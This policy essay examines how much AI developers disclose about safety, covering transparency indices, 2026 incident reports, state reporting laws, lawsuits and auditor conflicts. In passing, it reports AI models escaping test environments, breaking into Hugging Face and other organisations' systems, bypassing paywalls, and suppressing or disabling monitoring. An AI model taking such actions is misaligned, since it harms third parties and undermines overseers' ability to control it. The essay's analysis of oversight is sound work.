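Two regular assessments measure what developers make public. One of them, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Of these, 34 cover the data, labour and computing power that went into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 how people use it. Five of the 100 deal directly with risks. These cover whether the company lists the risks it considered, publishes its risk evaluations when it releases the model, gives outsiders the code and prompts to repeat those evaluations, and names the outside parties that tested the model.

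None of the 100 indicators covers what the company earns from the model, so a company could score 100 without telling customers anything about its margins. The closest indicators cover the cost of building the model, its largest business users and its biggest government contracts.

The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the fall in 2025 partly reflects changes in the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored below average. They also asked every company to submit a report on its own practices. Six companies, including Anthropic, did not, so the team searched for their information itself. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

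Some of the decline occurred because developers published less. For example, AI21 Labs published how much energy and computing power it used for training in its 2024 disclosures, but not in 2025. Among the larger developers, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

Most developers disclosed evaluations of their models' risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a high score may partly reflect a model having already seen the answers. In the economic models, a published score counts as verifiable evidence, but many of these scores are only partly verifiable.

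The index also found that companies selling mainly to businesses are more open. The four in this group, IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, averaged 68, compared with 29 for the other nine. The first three account for the higher average, since Amazon's 39 was slightly below the average for all companies. Business customers may ask harder questions before they sign a contract. The top three are also less famous than OpenAI or Google, so they may have to publish more to win over buyers who have other good options, as Onuchic's model predicts when demand is convex. Or they may have less to lose by describing their training data. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

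For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven expert reviewers read evidence collected up to 3 June and graded nine companies in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. They chose their own weights, and the institute published the averages. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) and Mistral came last with an F (0.33). Since the previous winter, the grades of OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai had fallen, and only Meta's had risen.

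In information sharing, one of the six areas, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a B−, and no other company received more than a D+. These grades only loosely measure how much companies disclose their safety findings, because the ten indicators include the reporting of serious incidents but also a company's stance on regulation, whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's survey. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places overall. This may be because open companies are more willing to reply, or because replying earned them credit that companies that didn't reply could not get.

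### The incident reports of summer 2026

Both indices closed before the most revealing disclosures. In July, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and reported on 30 July that models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

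That search missed some records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious. Anthropic was using one of its models to look for misconduct by others, which is a reason to want outsiders to check the result.

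On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

In October, Anthropic added a report on milder cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In these cases, for instance, models submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. The company left out the names of the organisations concerned, some of which had asked it to, and gave fewer details than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding this information protects third parties, but readers have to take the company's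 word for how minor the cases were.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the companies chose to reveal them. The argument is most convincing for Anthropic's first three cases, which nobody had detected when they happened. But Hugging Face's security team had noticed the attack by OpenAI's models, as Freedman and Hadfield say, so OpenAI could not count on keeping it secret.

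Anthropic's search fits the economic models in which a company can be silent and still honest. Before July it had nothing to report about break-ins because it had not looked for them. OpenAI's report made that position harder to maintain. Suppose one developer in five has had a break-in, and developers that search announce the result only if they find nothing. The silent developers are then those that found a break-in and those that have not searched.

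| Share of developers that have searched | Chance that a silent developer has had a break-in |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 71% |

When few companies search their records for such incidents, customers can infer little from a company that reports none. Once a leading company has shown that these incidents happen and that old records can reveal them, customers will expect other companies to look too, and staying silent will do those companies more harm. Anthropic went further than this simple example predicts, because it published bad news that it might have concealed. It may have feared that a victim would find out, wanted to protect its reputation for openness, or thought it right to tell people. None of these reasons involves customers learning about its profits.

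### Do companies that report to investors share more findings?

The table shows each company's record with investors next to its scores. "Listed" means that the company's shares, or its parent's, had traded publicly for years when Wan and colleagues scored it.

| Company | Status in 2025 | Transparency index, 2025 | Information sharing, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Listed | 95 | Not graded |
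| Google | Listed | 41 | B− |
| Amazon | Listed | 39 | Not graded |
| Meta | Listed | 31 | D+ |
| Alibaba | Listed | 26 | D |
| Writer | Private | 72 | Not graded |
| AI21 Labs | Private | 66 | Not graded |
| Anthropic | Private | 46 | B+ |
| OpenAI | Private | 35 | B− |
| DeepSeek | Private | 32 | D− |
| Mistral | Private | 18 | D− |
| Midjourney | Private | 14 | Not graded |
| xAI | Private | 14 | D |

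The listed companies average 46 on the transparency index and the private ones 37, but the listed average falls to 34 without IBM, so the gap is weak evidence that investor reporting encourages openness. Judging by a further split of the same scores, a company's customers seem to affect its openness much more than its shareholders do.

| Average score | Sells mainly to businesses | Other companies |
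|---|---|---|
| Listed | 67 | 33 |
| Private | 69 | 27 |

Among companies that sell mainly to businesses, the private ones score 2 points higher than the listed ones. Among the rest, the listed ones score 6 points higher. Most of these groups have only two or three companies, so neither difference means much.

Publicly listed and private companies get almost the same average grade for information sharing from the Future of Life Institute. On its numerical scale, the three listed companies average 1.67 and the five private ones 1.68. These averages exclude Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong only in January 2026.

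Even a large gap between listed and unlisted developers would be hard to interpret. Listed developers tend to be older and bigger, and most earn their money from something other than AI models. They also face different laws, and Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the European Union's code of practice for AI scored slightly higher than other companies. An unusually open company might also be more willing to list its shares.

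Anthropic and OpenAI make a closer comparison because in 2025 both were private American companies with similar products, and neither published its accounts. Anthropic disclosed more of the items on the index than OpenAI did. OpenAI disclosed only two that Anthropic didn't, which were a reward programme for people who find flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data. Investor reporting can't explain any of the 11-point gap between the two companies, which is larger than the 9-point gap between listed and private companies.

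None of these companies, listed or private, tells customers how much it earns on each AI model. In the economic models, what an adviser shares depends on whether customers have this information. Comparing Google with OpenAI therefore can't show the effect of disclosing it, even though Google's company accounts are published.

### Did Anthropic's reporting change after its prospectus?

Following one company over time avoids some of these difficulties, since Anthropic has the same founders and much the same business before and after October 2026. Its system cards from before and after the filing could be compared, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and the order of events would make it hard to interpret.

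| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic has filed a draft prospectus in confidence |
| 30 July | Three break-ins by its models |
| 9 September | A fourth break-in, and the wider search |
| 9 October | Milder cases of unintended behaviour |
| 23 October | Its assessment of the UK incident |
| 26 October | The prospectus, which mentions the four break-ins |

Anthropic was already publishing more about its models' behaviour before its accounts became public. In the October report on milder cases, it said it wanted to issue separate reports more often, besides a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months. If its disclosures continued to grow after 26 October, the prospectus might not have contributed to that growth.

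The "before" period also has no clear end date. Anthropic (2026) announced the draft almost five months before the public filing, so its staff knew by then at the latest that investors would probably read its accounts. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published on 10 September, already included guesses about how the company's lawyers would word the section on existential risk. Some of Anthropic's financial details had leaked through drafts and presentations to investors, and others had appeared in its partners' paperwork. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 documents naming Anthropic that other companies had filed with American regulators by mid-July, when Anthropic had filed none in public.

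Preparing to sell shares can also lead a developer to disclose more safety findings, even if customers learn nothing new about its motives. Investors can sue a company that hides an important risk, so Anthropic had good reason to include the break-ins in its prospectus and little to gain from denying them elsewhere. Lansing suggests that this legal risk was already affecting the company in September, when Amodei publicly agreed with a whistleblower's safety concerns while a draft confirming them was on file. If a listing makes a developer more open in this way, the cause is the threat of lawsuits, and requiring the developer to tell customers its margins would not have the same effect.

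The system cards describe different models, so a later card can contain less bad news even if the developer is just as open as before. For example, a developer might run the same 100 tests on two models and report every failure, with ten for the old model and four for the new one. A better measure would fix a list of tests in advance and count how many of the results each card includes. Even then, a change in that count would be difficult to attribute to the prospectus, because American states were introducing new reporting laws at the same time and the summer's incidents had changed what customers and officials wanted to know.

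Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would partly address this problem, because OpenAI faced many of the same laws and the same public alarm but had not published its accounts. For example, if both companies reported on 40 of 50 listed tests before October, and afterwards Anthropic reported on 30 and OpenAI still on 40, Anthropic's prospectus would be a more plausible cause than if both had dropped to 30. But the comparison would involve only two companies, and OpenAI had filed a draft prospectus of its own and was preparing for the same scrutiny.

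## Required reporting, outside audits and lawsuits

Onuchic's pessimistic result applies only to findings that a developer may withhold, because a developer can't respond to incentive disclosure by hiding a finding it has to publish. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety reporting, and the European Union has a voluntary code, so Onuchic's result now matters mainly for findings that developers may still withhold under these rules.

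### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws require identical safety frameworks and identical reports on new models. They differ on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern but adds a yearly outside audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. Companies can sign the European code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

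| Rule | What developers publish | What they send to officials | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | Model report by release. Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
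| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as in California | The same as in California, plus an ownership statement | Model report by release. Internal-use summaries normally every three months. Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | A safety framework and model reports | Incident reports and a disclosure statement | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
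| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Summaries of the framework and model report, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | The full framework and model report, and reports of serious incidents | Model report by release, with a short extension in some cases. Incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Customers see only part of what developers report. California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. From 2028, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will send the governor and legislature a yearly report on incidents, containing only anonymised and aggregated information. Customers may learn nothing about a model that a developer uses only internally.

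### What is still voluntary

The clinic-software firm's main worry, that a hidden instruction could make an assistant release a patient's records, falls outside all three state laws. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. California uses the same definition. A leak of one patient's records falls far short of this threshold, so a developer can test for that weakness and publish nothing.

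Even for catastrophic risks, the developer sets its own danger thresholds, decides which tests to run, and publishes summaries of the results. If a developer runs 12 tests of whether a model could attack a power grid and its framework covers eight of them, it must summarise the results of those eight, but no rule requires it to publish the scores or mention the other four. The European code is more specific. It names four risks that signatories must always assess (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, but it also leaves the choice of tests largely to the company.

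New York prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If the four unmentioned tests had gone badly, a summary describing the model as safe could break this rule. But a developer that doesn't mention an excellent score hasn't misled anyone about a danger. Onuchic's most pessimistic case depends on silence about good results, which the law therefore restricts much less than silence about bad ones.

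The rule on redactions should also help customers. A developer may remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must normally describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the original for five years. The description tells readers that something is missing, just as the researchers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiment told participants when an adviser had stayed silent.

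Incident reporting has a high threshold too. New York counts an incident as critical if it involves one of the following:

- Theft of a model's weights, or other unauthorised access to them, that leads to death or injury
- Actual harm from a catastrophic risk
- Loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke this

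The break-ins of summer 2026 injured nobody, as far as is known, so most of them would count as critical incidents only if the models had deceived their developers. Anthropic's models got out through an internet connection left open by mistake, so its first three cases would probably not have qualified. The 72-hour reporting period also starts only when the developer concludes that a critical incident has occurred or learns enough to believe one has, and Anthropic's break-ins were in its records for months before anyone looked.

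Developers also have to follow their own frameworks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of committing to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and then releasing new models without them. A company that fears such accusations can promise less, as Anthropic did when it wrote a separate, less detailed framework for the Californian law. The fines are small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

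### New York's ownership filing

None of these rules makes a developer reveal what it earns from each model. The closest existing requirement is section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, which also takes effect in January 2027. It bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its names, offices, contact people and main owners (New York Legislature, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

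If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, and anyone who held 5% in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only those who own at least 50%. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership or other important details change. The state can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information.

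The oversight office sees the whole filing. It must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the names of their contact people. Section 1428 leaves unclear whether the public can see who owns the developers. The exemption from public-records law covers incident reports and internal-use assessments but doesn't mention ownership statements, so a journalist could request one. The state might still refuse on other grounds, such as trade secrets.

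Ownership does reveal some motives. If the clinic-software firm learned that a cloud company owned 12% of a developer, it might be more careful about that cloud company's advice on which model to use. But two developers with identical owners could have opposite product margins and still file the same information. A rule that leaves those margins hidden should produce neither the harm nor the benefit that Onuchic's model predicts.

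The filing will reveal even less about listed companies. Google would presumably name its parent, Alphabet, whose ownership of Google is already public knowledge. Anthropic will no longer have to list its 5% holders once its shares trade publicly. Its co-founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but the law doesn't specify whether votes alone count as a 50% interest.

New York might be able to go further without a new law. The ownership statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can also consider extra publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could try to use these powers to make developers disclose their margins on each model. Developers would probably object that margins are trade secrets and have little to do with safety.

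### Lawsuits as a reason for silence

A developer might withhold a bad result because it fears a lawsuit, regardless of how much it earns on the model. Disclosing its profit margins would not remove that fear. A developer worried about lawsuits would hide bad results on all its products and have no reason to hide good ones. A developer steering customers toward its most profitable products, as in Onuchic's model, would hide bad results mainly on those products and would also hide some good results on the others.

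The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. According to officials cited in Brinsa's *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026), the investigation began before OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face, so that report can't have triggered it. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If a developer claimed in sales material for the clinic-software firm that its agents run in "contained" environments, the FTC could ask what evidence the developer had at the time.

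The FTC had filed no complaint by early October and hadn't said which products or legal theory it was pursuing. Nobody outside the agency can yet tell how heavily it will rely on what companies chose to publish. It plans to ask for information from METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Brinsa argues that an evaluation becomes a record rather than a reassurance once a regulator asks for the evaluator's files.

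California's case is further along. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the disputed practices (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

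Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The table draws on Boone's account and on the opening of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

| What the state alleges | Where the information came from |
|---|---|
| OpenAI promised close monitoring and secure test environments | Its own public assurances |
| It learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it | Its own account |
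| Its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off | A report it made in early October |
| More capable models are harder to supervise | Research it published a month later |
| It lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Its admission to the attorney general's office |
| Its agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases with health information | OpenAI and third parties |
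| Rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control | A statement by current and former employees |

OpenAI has supplied evidence against itself both voluntarily and under legal pressure, but the state also accuses it of revealing too little. Bonta says it answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, which he said every major AI lab faces. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can publish a great deal and still resist handing over internal documents.

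The two legal claims create different incentives. The deception claim depends on a gap between what OpenAI promised and what it did, and OpenAI could have narrowed that gap by publishing its failures earlier. The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so admitting a failure helps the state prove it. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to publish fewer reassurances and fewer details of incidents. Customers would lose a lot without the incident details but little without the reassurances, most of which a developer could make whether or not they were true.

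Other cases also show why published statements are convenient for plaintiffs. The Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in June, claims personal knowledge only of the company's public statements and pleads everything else on "information and belief", which lawyers use for allegations they can't vouch for directly. Eight more states sued on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Neely, a former lawyer, notes in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026) that those states attack what OpenAI said about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children, and not the danger of the model itself.

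Warning victims also carries a legal risk, because they may learn from the warning that they have a claim. Ruberry (2026), in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*, describes the company's growing legal exposure after it alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its models.

Leaving out organisations' names offers only limited protection. In November, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of incidents including a false tip to the Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall on Georgia's vote data. Both resemble the milder cases that Anthropic described in October without naming the organisations. If they are the same cases, reporters identified the organisations within days or weeks.

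So far, legal pressure hasn't stopped the companies from publishing. OpenAI released its October and November reports after receiving California's subpoena, and Anthropic published two incident reports in October, after the FTC confirmed its investigation. Outsiders can't know what the companies left out, and California's suit is too recent to have had a visible effect. But fear of lawsuits is at least as plausible a reason to withhold findings as hidden profit margins are, and the companies have said much more about that fear.

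### Protecting developers that report

Confidential reporting could get findings to officials without giving attackers instructions or competitors something to quote. New York's law provides for confidential reporting of critical incidents. Officials elsewhere may still not see the reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange them securely through a platform that financial regulators already use.

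A New York developer can still be sued even though its reports are confidential. The oversight office must consider passing incident reports to the state's attorney general, and the law preserves every remedy available under other laws. A developer that keeps quiet because it fears the attorney general therefore has almost as much reason to worry about filing a confidential report as a public one.

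Legal protection would address that fear, and American aviation has a limited version of it. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes within ten days to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but not if the mistake involved an accident or a crime.

Suppose a developer's model has broken into another company's computers, and there is a 20% chance that outsiders will discover the break-in by themselves. Lawsuits over it would cost the developer $100 million, or $300 million if the developer had known and kept quiet. The table gives the expected cost in millions of dollars with no special rule, with legal protection for developers that report, and with a heavier penalty for concealment.

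| Rule | Developer never looks | Developer finds it and reports | Developer finds it and conceals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Reporting halves the cost of lawsuits | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Penalty for concealment doubles | 20 | 100 | 120 |

Either rule would make a developer that knew about the break-in report it, but the heavier penalty would do so without reducing what victims can recover, which is a good argument against legal protection. On legal grounds alone, though, the developer would still be better off never looking, and only a duty to look would change that. If courts treated a failure to look as harshly as concealment, never looking would also cost 60, and a developer with legal protection would do best to look and report. In its complaint, California moves in this direction by blaming OpenAI for signs that it "ignored or missed" as well as for what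 it knew.

Legal protection could also lead a company to report an incident mainly to gain immunity, and people harmed by the incident might then get no compensation. Narrower protection would stop plaintiffs from using the report itself but let them prove the same facts in other ways. Victims could then still sue, although some would never find out that they had a case.

Secrecy also doesn't help the clinic-software firm, which has to choose a model without seeing the reports. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) complains that the state will keep the reports from the public. A health-data regulator might see them, since the New York office may share reports with other government bodies. A reasonable compromise would keep technical details confidential but require the developer to warn affected customers and publish the number and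 type of incidents.

### Independent audits

An auditor with access to a developer's records can check for missing results, for example by comparing the published summary with the tests the company ran. Customers can't do this, however much they know about the company's motives. An auditor might also have settled the disputes in which OpenAI and xAI denied that their own rules applied to a new model.

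Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly audit. Its law was signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. The audit checks whether a developer complies with its obligations, so a developer whose framework requires only easy tests can pass by running them and reporting the results. New York and California instead require a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators. The European code asks signatories to have independent evaluators test their models, but excuses a company if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

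Under Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This gives the auditor a conflict of interest much like that of a stock analyst whose bank wants business from the company the analyst covers. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years if its report is favourable. An unfavourable report would cost it $10 million. If a lenient report carries a 10% chance of a $50 million penalty, its expected cost is $5 million, so the auditor would expect to lose less by being lenient.

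If the state assigned auditors, an auditor wouldn't lose the contract for writing a harsh report. If officials repeated enough audits to raise the chance of catching a lenient auditor above 20%, auditors would no longer profit from leniency. Developers could still cover the cost. From January 2027, section 1428 will make large developers pay a share of the oversight office's expenses, and New York could fund audits the same way without letting developers choose the auditors.

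New York legislators have proposed something closer to this. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in late October, that would have state-licensed independent examiners evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. It would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they have no product on sale. Licensing would let the state set standards of independence and remove examiners who broke them, but it wouldn't by itself prevent a developer from picking the most lenient licensed examiner.

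Access can influence an evaluator as much as money does, because even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism if it wants to be invited back. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only a few days and limited information. The FTC's interest in METR's files could also make developers warier of letting evaluators in, unless the law requires them to.

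Anthropic's arrangement with METR addresses some of these problems. Neely reports that six METR staff now have nearly the same access as the company's risk teams, including access to its hardware, offices and internal tools. METR will publish its own risk assessments, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. But Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. The arrangement is also voluntary, so a developer with more to hide could decline to make one.

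Rules about payment also don't cover the jobs that auditors may want later. Horton, Serafeim and Wu found that bank analysts flattered potential employers, and AI policy has a similarly small job market. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) recommends ways of checking developers' claims under SB 53. One member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the Californian agency that receives incident reports, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. The report lists these moves, and nothing suggests that they affected its conclusions. An audit firm's staff could be tempted to please a potential employer, with less publicity. A waiting period before they could work for a company they had audited would reduce that temptation.

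Incentive disclosure may work better for auditors than for developers, because an auditor can turn down a consulting contract or a shareholding, much as some advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments could refuse the conflict. Still, disclosure alone appears to have done little to reduce bias among stock analysts outside the Global Settlement. American law goes beyond disclosure for accountants, barring them from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. A similar ban would suit AI auditors, who could otherwise earn more from advising a developer on its safety tests than from checking them.
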